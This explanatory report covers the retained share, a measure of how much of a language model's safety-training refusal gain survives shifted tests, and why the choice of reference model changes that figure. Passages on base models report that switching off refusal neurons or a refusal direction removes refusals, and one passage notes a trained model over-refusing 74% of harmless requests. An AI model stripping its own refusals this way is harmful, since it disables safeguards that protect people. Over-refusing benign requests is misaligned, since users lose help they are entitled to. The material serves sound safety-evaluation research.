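# Choosing the reference model for measuring how much of a safety training gain survives distribution shift

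## What the retained share measures and why it needs a reference model

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers can train on only a sample of such requests, and people then send the model different ones, such as requests in a new language, inside a longer task, or through software that lets the model take actions. The retained share measures how much of the improvement from safety training remains on these unfamiliar requests. It is the improvement on unfamiliar requests divided by the improvement on familiar ones. Calculating either improvement requires a starting score, which comes from a second model called the reference model.

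### From pretraining to refusal

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a base model. A base model has learned a lot of information, but it continues text and does not yet reliably behave as an assistant.

Post-training turns it into one. A common first step is instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in which the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) often follows, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, went through both steps. Its developers pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), completed the base model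 in two shorter stages, and then applied SFT, a preference-training stage and RL (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). They released the saved model from the end of each stage, so outsiders can test what each one changed.

Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes its aim as a model that refuses those requests and stays helpful on benign ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes two common recipes: some developers train a base model directly on safe answers, and others first tune it to follow instructions and then train it on preferences between safer and less safe answers.

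The resulting behaviour is usually a refusal, a short reply in which the model declines to help. Refusals can be very uniform. When Zhang and colleagues gave 1,000 harmful instructions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, half of the replies began with "I cannot provide information".

The examples below use the refusal rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model declines, as the safety score. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so researchers separately test models on harmless requests that look harmful. The retained share covers only the harmful requests.

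### Familiar and shifted tests

An in-distribution test consists of new requests of the same kind as the safety training data, usually obtained by holding some of that data back. Kumar and colleagues split their collection of safe and unsafe answers about 70/10/20, trained on the largest part and tested on the final 20%. The test requests do not appear in the training data, but they come from the same sources.

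A shifted test differs from the training data in a way the researcher chooses, such as language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a model that was trained for safety in 44 languages and then tested on harmful requests in 60, including 16 that the safety data had not covered. Attacks succeeded almost as rarely in those 16 languages as in the other 44, with a gap of at most 1.2 percentage points.

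A change of task format can do far more damage. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models on five hazardous robot tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when asked in text for instructions, but only 19% of the time when they saw camera images and steered a simulated robot's grippers. Part of the drop might have come from failing to recognise objects such as the can, so the researchers also tried telling the models what every object was when they controlled the robot, and the models still refused only 18% of the time.

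A retained share requires both tests to produce the same kind of score, which rules out some published pairs of results. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, measure in-distribution success by how often the trained model gives the safe answer of a pair a higher probability than the unsafe one. On their three shifted tests, they count harmful responses instead. Each measure is reasonable for its own purpose, but dividing one by the other would give a meaningless number.

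### The formula

Write T for the trained model, the model after the safety training under study, and R for the reference model. Each takes both tests, which gives four scores:

| Score | What it is | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| T_in | Trained model's refusal rate on the in-distribution test | 90% |
| T_out | Trained model's refusal rate on the shifted test | 60% |
| R_in | Reference model's refusal rate on the in-distribution test | 0% |
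| R_out | Reference model's refusal rate on the shifted test | 0% |

The safety gain on a test is the trained model's score minus the reference model's score on that same test. The retained share is the ratio of the two gains:

retained share = (T_out − R_out) / (T_in − R_in)

In the running example, the trained model refuses 90% of harmful requests in distribution and 60% under shift. If the reference model refuses none in either setting, the retained share is (60 − 0) / (90 − 0), or about 0.67, which means that two thirds of the gain from safety training survives the shift.

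The retained share is 1 if the gain is as large on the shifted test as on the familiar one, and 0 if the trained model does only as well as the reference model on the shifted test. Provided there was a gain on the familiar test, the share is negative if the trained model does worse than the reference model on the shifted test, and above 1 if the gain is larger there than on the familiar test.

The ratio separates how strong the training was from how much of its effect survives the shift, whereas the simpler measure, the drop of 30 points, depends on both. A second, weakly trained model that refuses 45% of requests in distribution and 15% under shift also drops 30 points. With a reference model that refuses nothing, however, its share is 0.33, half that of the model in the running example.

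Dividing the trained model's two scores directly, without a reference model, is equivalent to setting R_in and R_out to zero in the formula. With the robot figures, this gives 19/73, or 0.26. Reading 0.26 as the surviving share of safety training therefore assumes that, without that training, the models would have refused none of these requests in either setting. Sun and colleagues do not need this assumption because they measure how often models refuse, not how much of the refusal came from safety training. A claim about what training added needs either this assumption or measured reference scores.

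### Candidate reference models

Researchers have four main candidates for the model to subtract.

- A base model comes straight from pretraining, and subtracting its score shows what post-training as a whole added, instruction tuning included.
- A helpful-only model is an assistant meant to comply with every request, harmful ones included, so subtracting its score shows what safety training adds to a model that already follows instructions.
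- An earlier checkpoint is a saved copy of the same model from before the safety training under study, and subtracting its score shows what changed after that point.
- A matched control run starts from the same place and trains for the same amount, with ordinary data in place of the safety data, so subtracting its score shows what the safety data added beyond the effect of more training.

The same trained model can be safer than one reference model and less safe than another. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, and had another model judge which answers were unsafe. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.0% after instruction tuning and 3.9% after the final RL stage. The finished model is therefore 35.1 points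 safer than the base model, a gain that reflects all of post-training. It is also 0.9 points less safe than the instruction-tuned checkpoint, a loss that reflects only the stages after instruction tuning.

Matched control runs are the most expensive of the four, since someone has to train a second model just for comparison. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) did something close to this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They mixed a small amount of data on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary RL training, then compared the result with baselines that had the same starting point and used the same amount of RL computation. Their model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 shifted benchmarks, and extra RL computation cannot explain the difference.

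The zeros in the running example are a simplification, because reference models sometimes refuse too. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that even the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused harmful or dual-use biology tasks.

### The other "reference model"

The phrase "reference model" also has an established meaning inside direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method of safety training, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. DPO works from triples: a request x, a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻. Training adjusts the model to reduce the following quantity, averaged over all the triples:

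−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives a response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability the DPO reference model gives it. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training penalises movement away from the DPO reference model. The quantity shrinks when the model in training raises the probability of the safe response more than that of the unsafe one, relative to the DPO reference model.

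The DPO reference model shapes the trained model's weights, and nobody has to test its safety. The reference model for a retained share doesn't need to influence training. Researchers run it on the two tests and subtract its scores from the trained model's. The same model can serve both purposes, as when a researcher uses an earlier checkpoint as the DPO reference and later subtracts that checkpoint's refusal rate, but the two choices can differ. Kumar and colleagues replace the DPO reference model twice during their staged training, so a single trained model has three DPO references in succession. A reader who wanted to calculate that model's retained share would still have to choose a reference model for the subtraction.

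### Two senses of "survives"

Researchers also use "survives" in two senses. A safety gain can survive a change in the test, where the same model receives different requests. The retained share measures this kind of survival, and the robot study is an example of it. A gain can also survive further training, where someone trains the model for another purpose and then repeats the same test.

The arithmetic is nearly identical. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, worked with four open models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools in which a model might, for example, have to free disk space without deleting important files. A judge model scored safety from 0 to 3, so the scores are not refusal rates. Plaut trained each model on safety (S), then trained the result on helpfulness (S,H), and separately trained the original model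 on helpfulness alone (H). The share of the safety gain that persisted is:

(Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)) / (Safety(S) − Safety(H))

The retained share averaged 0.84, with individual results from 0.64 to 1.05. A value of 0 would mean that helpfulness training had removed all of the gain from safety training, and 1 that it had removed none of it.

This formula uses the model trained on helpfulness alone as its zero point. Plaut considered using the original model but rejected it, reasoning that its scores reflect its developer's decisions rather than the dynamics of the training under study. Because the test never changes, the same reference score can be used in both the numerator and the denominator. If the test changed, the formula would need two reference scores, R_in and R_out. The experiment also shows that the model used as the anchor in DPO can differ from the one used as the reference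 for measurement. In the second round of DPO, the anchor was the safety-trained model S, but Plaut subtracted H's score.

Papers in this area use terms loosely, so readers have to check which sense is meant. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use safety "retention" to mean survival through further training. In one of their experiments, a Mistral 7B model gave harmful answers to 10.5% of test requests after safety training and to 70.1% after further fine-tuning on ordinary data. That is a severe loss, but the test requests stayed the same, so the result does not indicate how the model would handle a shifted test.

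Both senses can also appear in one experiment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes three versions of a model: one trained on about 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, one trained on as many in which they behave badly, and one trained on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions scored in the expected order. On tests where the model acted as an agent, their average scores did not differ significantly, so the effect did not survive the change in the test. OpenAI also found that the harm from the bad-behaviour documents tended to disappear during the reasoning training, so that effect did not survive further training.

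On one of that study's chat tests, a set of difficult moral trade-offs, the version trained on good behaviour scored higher than the version that had skipped the documents but lower than the version trained on bad behaviour. Whether the good-behaviour documents appear to help or hurt on that test therefore depends on which of the other two versions is used as the reference.

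## How refusals already present in the reference model change the retained share

The running example's retained share of 0.67 is based on a reference model that refuses nothing. Many reference models, including base models, already refuse some harmful requests. These refusals change both the numerator and the denominator of the retained share, so it can rise or fall.

### One trained model, five reference models

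The table below varies only the reference model. The trained model's refusal rate stays at 90% in distribution and 60% under shift. The numbers are hypothetical, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| R_in | R_out | Safety gain in distribution | Safety gain under shift | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 60 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
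| 0 | 40 | 90 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |

The (0, 0) row is the running example, where the share equals the raw ratio T_out / T_in, or 60/90.

A reference model that refuses 40% of requests on both tests takes 40 points off each gain, lowering it from 90 to 50 in distribution and from 60 to 20 under shift. That removes two thirds of the gain under shift but less than half of the gain in distribution, so the retained share falls to 0.40. The trained model still drops 30 points between the tests, but those 30 points are now a larger fraction of the in-distribution gain, which is 50 points instead of 90.

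The (40, 0) model refuses some in-distribution requests and none of the shifted ones. This could happen if it had learned to refuse in English but not in the language of the shifted test. The gain from safety training is then 50 points in distribution (90 − 40) and 60 under shift (60 − 0), so the retained share is 60/50 = 1.20.

The (0, 40) model complies with every familiar request but already declines many of the shifted ones. This can happen when safety training targets a narrow kind of request that general-purpose models allow, and the shifted test contains requests that are more obviously dangerous. Training then adds only 20 of the 60 points under shift, compared with all 90 in distribution, so the retained share is 20/90, or 0.22.

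The (30, 20) model refuses a third as often as the trained model on each test. Subtracting its scores therefore removes a third of each gain and leaves the retained share at 0.67. A reference model can refuse often without changing the retained share.

If the pass mark required safety training to keep at least half of its effect under shift, this trained model would pass with three of the reference models and fail with (40, 40) and (0, 40). Regulatory guidelines in medicine recommend a similar rule for trials that compare a new treatment with an existing one. According to *Interpretation of active-control randomised trials*, the new treatment has to preserve a chosen fraction of the existing treatment's effect, conventionally 50%.

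### The rule for inflation and deflation

A general rule comes from subtracting the raw ratio from the retained share and putting both over a common denominator:

(T_out − R_out) / (T_in − R_in) − T_out / T_in = (T_out · R_in − T_in · R_out) / (T_in · (T_in − R_in))

If R_in is above zero, taking T_in · R_in out of the top line as a common factor gives:

retained share = T_out / T_in + [ R_in / (T_in − R_in) ] · ( T_out / T_in − R_out / R_in )

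If safety training produced a gain in distribution, the term in square brackets is positive, so the sign of the last bracket determines whether the share is above or below the raw ratio. Pre-existing refusals raise the share above the raw ratio when R_out / R_in is less than T_out / T_in, and lower it when R_out / R_in is greater. When the two ratios are equal, as with 20/30 and 60/90, the share equals the raw ratio.

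A reference model with the same non-zero score on both tests always lowers the retained share of a trained model that does worse under shift, because R_out / R_in is 1 and T_out / T_in is less than 1.

There is also a more intuitive way to see the rule. The trained model's score on each test is the reference model's score plus the gain, so the raw ratio is a weighted average of two things: how well the pre-existing refusals carry over to the shifted test, and how well the gain does. With the (40, 40) model, 40 of the trained model's 90 points were there already and carried over in full. For the total to carry over at 0.67, the other 50 points must have carried over at only 0.40. (These are net figures. The trained model may have started refusing some requests and stopped refusing others, and subtracting percentages cannot show that.)

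The rule holds only when R_in is above zero and the trained model scores higher than the reference model in distribution. When R_in is zero, R_out / R_in is undefined and the original formula reduces to (T_out − R_out) / T_in, so any refusals by the reference model under shift lower the share. When the trained model scores below the reference model in distribution, the term in square brackets becomes negative and the rule's directions reverse. The share also becomes misleading. If the trained model scores 90 in distribution and 60 under shift, and the reference model scores 95 and 65, the share is (60 − 65) / (90 − 95), or 1.00. This looks like perfect retention, although training lowered the refusal rate by five points on both tests.

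"Inflate" and "deflate" here mean raising or lowering the retained share relative to the raw ratio, which is not necessarily correct. When the reference model already refuses some requests, the share calculated after subtracting its refusal rate is the better estimate of how much of the training's own effect survived.

The deflation can be large. For example, in *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation and targeted persuasion. One version of the training raised the refusal rate on such requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. On three benchmarks of more general harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose from 73.74% to 99.86%.

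Dividing the trained model's score on the general benchmarks by its score on the political test gives 1.18, which would suggest that the training worked better on general harms than on its own subject. Subtracting the starting scores before dividing gives 26.12/75.28, or 0.35. This figure is only a rough guide, because one judge model counted refusals on the political test and another counted unsafe content on the benchmarks. Even so, most of the safety on the general benchmarks was clearly there before the training.

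The starting score also limits the retained share here. Only 26.26 points were left to gain on the general benchmarks, so even a perfect trained model would have had a retained share of 0.35. The training removed nearly every unsafe answer that remained, so a share of 0.35 does not mean that two thirds of its effect vanished. But the trained model also refused 74% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, up from 2% before the training.

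The size of the correction depends on R_in / (T_in − R_in), which grows quickly as the reference model's score approaches the trained model's. With R_in at 40 it is 0.8. It can be far larger in practice, as Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, inadvertently show. Their subject is mathematics, with accuracy in place of refusal rate, but one of their measures has the same formula as the retained share. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model on 1,000 problems in English and then tested it in English and ten other languages:

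| | English | Average of ten other languages | Second score divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.80% | 48.52% | 0.649 |
| After training | 79.20% | 51.74% | 0.653 |
| Gain in points | 4.40 | 3.22 | 0.73 |

The ratios before and after training differ by less than 0.005, but the subtraction raises the result by about 0.08 because it multiplies that difference by R_in / (T_in − R_in), which is 74.80/4.40, or 17. The result also depends on how the calculation uses the starting score. For the same training run, Yang and colleagues report 1.16 when they divide each gain by the starting accuracy, and 0.40 when they express it as a share of the room for improvement.

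### Measuring the reference model only once

Subtracting the reference model's in-distribution refusal rate from both of the trained model's scores is correct only if the reference model refuses equally often on both tests. For example, if it refuses 40% of requests in distribution, subtracting 40 points from the shifted score is correct only if it also refuses 40% of the shifted requests. A single measurement is enough when the test stays the same, as in Plaut's study of further training.

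The calculation becomes (T_out − R_in) / (T_in − R_in), and its error is:

single-measurement share − retained share = (R_out − R_in) / (T_in − R_in)

For the (40, 0) reference model, the calculated retained share falls from 1.20 to (60 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 0.40, because the researcher has subtracted the model's 40 points of in-distribution refusals from the shifted test, where it had none. The gain was larger under shift than in distribution, but it now looks as though more than half of it was lost.

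The mistake can also overstate the retained share. For the (0, 40) model, the single measurement gives 0.67 instead of the correct 0.22, because it counts as a training gain 40 points that the reference model already had. For the (30, 20) model, it gives 0.50 instead of 0.67. It gives the correct share only for the two reference models that score the same on both tests.

The problem can't be detected from the result alone. The single measurement gives 0.40 for both (40, 40) and (40, 0), although training added 20 points under shift in the first case and 60 in the second. When the trained model does worse under shift, the single measurement also never gives a share above 1, so the cases with the largest errors may look the most ordinary.

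Vaccine researchers call the equivalent assumption the constancy assumption. When they cannot give anyone a placebo, they may compare a new vaccine with an established one and assume that the established vaccine's effect in an earlier trial still holds in the new trial. *COVID-19 vaccine trials* gives the example of a vaccine that is 95% effective over two months and 88% effective over six. If the earlier trial lasted two months and the new one lasts six, the 95% figure overstates the established vaccine's effectiveness in the new trial. Vaccine researchers may have no way to measure the correct figure, but a researcher with access to the reference model can usually measure its counterpart by running that model on the shifted test as well.

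### How the reference model can reverse a ranking

Researchers often calculate retained shares to compare training methods. An imperfect reference model may distort one method's retained share more than another's, even when both are measured against the same reference. Suppose, again with constructed numbers, that method A produces a model that scores 90 in distribution and 60 under shift, and method B produces one that scores 70 and 50.

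| Reference model's score on both tests | Retained share, method A | Retained share, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

B leads when the reference model is at zero, but A leads when it is at 40 on both tests, even though the trained models are the same in each row.

The reversal happens because the reference score changes the ratio of the two methods' gains but not the ratio of their drops. A drops 30 points under shift and B drops 20, so A's drop is always 1.5 times B's. When the reference model refuses nothing, the in-distribution gains are 90 and 70, and A's is about 1.3 times B's. When the reference score is 40, the gains are 50 and 30, and A's is about 1.7 times B's. The two methods retain equal shares at a reference score of 30, where A's gain is also 1.5 times B's.

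Method A's model refuses more harmful requests than method B's on both tests, regardless of the reference model. Someone choosing which model to release would have reason to prefer A on these scores, even where B has the higher retained share.

Comparisons become harder still when each method has its own starting model. Yang and colleagues gave the same English-only training to three versions of a Qwen model and compared each with its own starting point. After training, the instruction-tuned version had the highest average accuracy across languages (23.5%) but the lowest transfer index (1.23), while a version specialised in mathematics had the lowest accuracy (19.4%) and the highest index (2.12). Their index divides each gain by the starting accuracy, so it is not a retained share, but it has the same weakness for ranking models, because a high value may come from the training, a poor starting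 score, or both.

### Shares above 1 and below 0

A share above 1 means that the trained model's gain is larger under shift, not that the model is safer there. With the (40, 0) reference model, the share is 1.20 even though the trained model's refusal rate drops from 90% to 60%. If there is a gain in distribution, the share exceeds 1 exactly when the reference model's refusal rate falls by more points under shift than the trained model's does. Here the reference model's rate falls by 40 points and the trained model's by 30.

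Kumar and colleagues report results that fit this pattern. They sorted the harmful prompts in their evaluation by category and compared their staged training method with standard DPO. In categories that were common in the training data, the rate of harmful responses was 16.5% with standard DPO and 4.4% with the staged method. In categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, the rates were 29.7% and 7.5%. If the common categories are the familiar test and the rare ones are the shifted test, the staged method's gains over standard DPO are 12.1 and 22.2 points, and the retained share is 1.83.

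The staged model is still slightly less safe in the rare categories. The retained share is so high because the standard DPO model, used as the zero point, does much worse there and leaves more room for improvement. The staged method removed about three quarters of the remaining harmful responses in both groups.

The same result would look unremarkable with a different reference model. Kumar and colleagues started from models without safety guardrails, which gave harmful responses to 73% to 94% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. If those models were equally unsafe in common and rare categories, using them as the reference would give a retained share of about 0.96.

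Random variation can also push a share past 1. Plaut's highest value, 1.05, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.38, and Plaut suggests the excess may be noise.

The retained share can be negative even when the trained model refuses most shifted requests. Suppose the reference model in the running example refused nothing in distribution and 70% of requests under shift. The trained model would still refuse 60% of the shifted requests, but its share would be −0.11 because training would have made it less safe on them.

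Negative retained shares are fairly common in capabilities research. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the areas the training covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere, a retained share of −1.11.

Statisticians who estimate what proportion of an effect passes through an intermediate cause have the same problem, because their estimates can also fall below zero or above one. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* concludes that such an estimate has no meaningful interpretation as a proportion. The same is true of the retained share, since a model cannot keep 183% or −111% of a gain. The sign of a negative share is still informative if the gain in distribution was positive, but its size can mislead. One coding model in the study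 by Hu and colleagues gained 30.12 points in its own area and lost 23.31 elsewhere, for a share of −0.77. That looks milder than the average share of −1.11, although the model lost about seven times as many points outside its area as the average.

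## Base pretrained models as the zero point

A reference model that refused nothing would make the retained share simple to calculate and interpret, but most base models refuse a good part of the harmful requests researchers test them on, even though nobody has yet trained them to be assistants. At least one recent base model refuses nearly all of them.

### Why researchers start from a base model

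The main argument for using a base model as the zero point is that it comes before all assistant training, so nothing the developer does in post-training can affect its score.

Base models are also easy to obtain. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish the base model alongside the chat version. Checkpoints from the training stages between the two, such as those available for Olmo 3, are less common.

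Another argument for base models is that a researcher who adds safety training to a chat model starts from an unknown amount of earlier safety training. A base model appears to avoid this problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the structure of safety-training answers affects needless refusals, runs its main experiments on base models because developers do not disclose how they aligned their official chat versions. Those versions also differ widely, and one of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests.

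### How often base models refuse

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of that assumption. It compared three base models, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, with their chat versions. Each model received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. An answer counted as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

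The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals depended to some degree on whether a request was harmful. Post-training added an average of 42 points to the refusal rate on harmful requests, and more than half of the chat models' rate was already present in the base models.

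Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates, since small changes to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output. They also credit Qi and colleagues (2024) with finding refusals earlier in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and the first Gemma 7B.

Two papers give rates for newer models. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for the parts of a base model that produce refusals and measured how often three base models refused before any alignment. Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, gave 200 plainly worded harmful requests to three base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

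| Base model | Harmful requests from | Base model refuses | Instruction-tuned version refuses | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | BeaverTails | 15.6% | not reported | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 35.2% | not reported | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 48.0% | not reported | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | HarmBench | 55.4% | not reported | Yu and colleagues |
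| Qwen-2.5-7B | HarmBench | 61.0% | not reported | Yu and colleagues |
| Ministral-3-8B | GuidedBench | 29.5% | 85.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GuidedBench | 47.5% | 96.0% | Peng and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GuidedBench | 97.5% | 100.0% | Peng and colleagues |

The base model of Qwen3.5-9B is the hardest to use as a zero point. It declined all but five of the 200 requests, so post-training could raise its refusal rate by at most 2.5 points. If those requests were the in-distribution test, the denominator of the retained share would depend on just five answers.

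Neither a model's size nor its status as a base model predicts the rate. All the models in the table have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and their refusal rates run from 15.6% to 97.5%. Three of the figures are close to 48%, but this is a coincidence, since the models and the requests differ. The ranking of two models can also change with the test. Qwen-2.5-7B refused less often than Llama-3-8B on BeaverTails and more often on HarmBench. The methods for counting refusals differed slightly, which may explain some of this, and the BeaverTails test used only about 50 requests. Still, a researcher can't take a base model's refusal rate from someone else's paper and subtract it.

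Yu and colleagues tested whether these refusals come from specific neurons or are accidents of a model continuing text. They searched each base model for a small set of neurons, under 1% of the total, that could produce refusals on their own, and then switched those neurons off. In Llama-3-8B, refusals on HarmBench fell from 55.4% to zero, and the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer, rose from 48.4% to 91.2%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons reduced refusals only to 37.7% and barely changed the attack success rate, which was 49.1%.

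Kissane and colleagues had reached a similar result with a different method. In a chat model, one direction in activation space largely controls refusal. They extracted this direction from the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. Adding it to the base models' activations made those models refuse more, and removing it nearly stopped them refusing. In these two families, post-training therefore seems to strengthen a refusal mechanism that pretraining had already built, and a safety gain measured from the base model is the size of that strengthening.

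### Where the refusals come from

Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so the explanations are based on a few open models, some technical reports and a handful of experiments in which researchers changed the data. Four causes come up repeatedly.

**Chatbot text on the web.** Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted many of its answers online, including refusals. A model pretrained on later web pages could learn to refuse from them. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 do often refuse in words that a chat model might use.

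Base models don't seem to need chatbot text in their training data to refuse harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues found that the LLaMA 1 base model refused about half of them, even though Meta collected all its web data before ChatGPT came out. Llama 2 7B, one of the base models that Qi and colleagues had tested, is further evidence, because its knowledge cutoff of September 2022 also predates ChatGPT.

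Chatbot text may still shape how newer models refuse. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. When the researchers strengthened refusal inside the LLaMA 1 base model, it often said it didn't understand the request or couldn't do it. Removing the refusal direction worked on the other two base models but did not stop LLaMA 1 from refusing. These differences would make sense if newer models learned to refuse partly from chatbot transcripts. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, and a comparison of three models cannot separate the two explanations.

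If LLaMA 1 did not learn to refuse from chatbot output, it may have learned from ordinary text, in which human assistants, clerks and forum members often turn down improper requests. Tests of base models usually label the two speakers "User" and "Assistant", which encourages the model to write the reply a respectable assistant would give. One commenter on the study said a base model would probably predict a less scrupulous reply from a "henchman".

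This account fits both LLaMA 1 and Pythia 12B, an older open model trained on a public dataset called the Pile. In the discussion under the study, one contributor reported that Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. Another participant searched the Pile for refusals like Pythia's and found none. The explanation remains plausible, but nobody in the discussion could identify the text responsible.

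**Instruction data mixed into pretraining.** Many developers now end pretraining with a stage called mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model was trained on, describes this stage as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve targeted skills such as mathematics. These mixtures can contain the same kind of data used in instruction tuning. The OLMo 2 mixture included FLAN, a large set of tasks phrased as instructions. Ettinger and colleagues also used FLAN in the mid-training of Olmo 3, where it supplied 5.0% of 100 billion tokens. Another 1.1% came from Tulu 3, a collection of requests and answers made for supervised fine-tuning.

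The full Tulu 3 collection includes two safety datasets. If the portion used in Olmo 3's mid-training kept them, the base model had trained on examples of refusal before post-training began. According to commenters who quoted the technical report for Alibaba's Qwen2, its pretraining data contained instruction data and synthetic text written by earlier Qwen models. A model trained on the output of a chat model may learn to refuse as that model does.

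In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the Olmo 3 base model begin its replies with "I'm sorry" and compared its internal states with those that documents from its training data produce. This opening moved the model's states closer to those that refusal text produces.

That is a correlation, but the same researchers showed causation for a different behaviour. In Olmo's mid-training data, synthetic reasoning traces usually open with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the mixture and trained the model again. When they made it start its answers to mathematics problems with "Chicken", it got 37.2% right, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited mixture. An association in a fairly small share of late training data can evidently control a base model's behaviour. An equivalent edit to the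 refusals in a mid-training mixture would show how much of a base model's refusal rate comes from them.

Google filtered unsafe content out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and another commenter on the 2024 study argued that this could indirectly produce refusals. If the data contain few examples of people complying with harmful requests, refusal becomes a more likely continuation. Peng and colleagues also list filtering and safety examples deliberately added to the pretraining data as possible reasons for the rates they found, but they tested neither.

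The closest experiments give filtering little support. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared a model pretrained on raw web text with one pretrained only on passages rated completely safe. Both then had the same safety tuning, followed by fine-tuning on mathematics. The attack success rate was 38.8% for the raw-text model and 43.8% for the filtered-text model. The researchers think a model that has never been exposed to unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it.

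A second experiment used an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, removed every pretraining passage explaining how to cause a harmful effect, but kept passages that described side effects. After refusal training, the model still gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests when an attacker wrote the first word of its reply. It had inferred how to cause harmful effects from the descriptions of side effects. Both experiments suggest that removing text has less influence than adding refusals. However, they tested models after post-training, so they do not rule out that filtering raises a base model's own refusal rate.

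### Safety training moved into pretraining

Some researchers now deliberately include refusals in pretraining because they think safety behaviour learned only at the end of training is shallow and easily lost. A base model used to calculate the retained share can therefore already contain part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Maini and colleagues built the fullest example, a family of models with 1.7 billion parameters called SafeLM. They trained a classifier on 10,000 passages that GPT-4 had rated for harmfulness, and used it to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5. What happened to a passage then depended on its score:

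- Another model rewrote moderately harmful passages so that they explained the danger or the history behind the material.
- The worst passages, with scores of 4 and 5, became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and gives a reason.
- The researchers also turned those dialogues into articles that taught the same moral lesson in the form of ordinary educational web pages.

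They added these ingredients one at a time and measured the attack success rate after safety tuning and the fine-tuning on mathematics. The rate was 43.8% with filtering alone and fell to 33.6% with the rewritten passages, 25.1% with the refusal dialogues and 23.0% with the moral articles. Adding refusal dialogues to pretraining made a model safer even though every version later went through the same safety tuning.

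The full recipe also uses a special warning tag, which the researchers scattered through harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam looks one step ahead and drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The table gives attack success rates at three stages, so lower rates are safer.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
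|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

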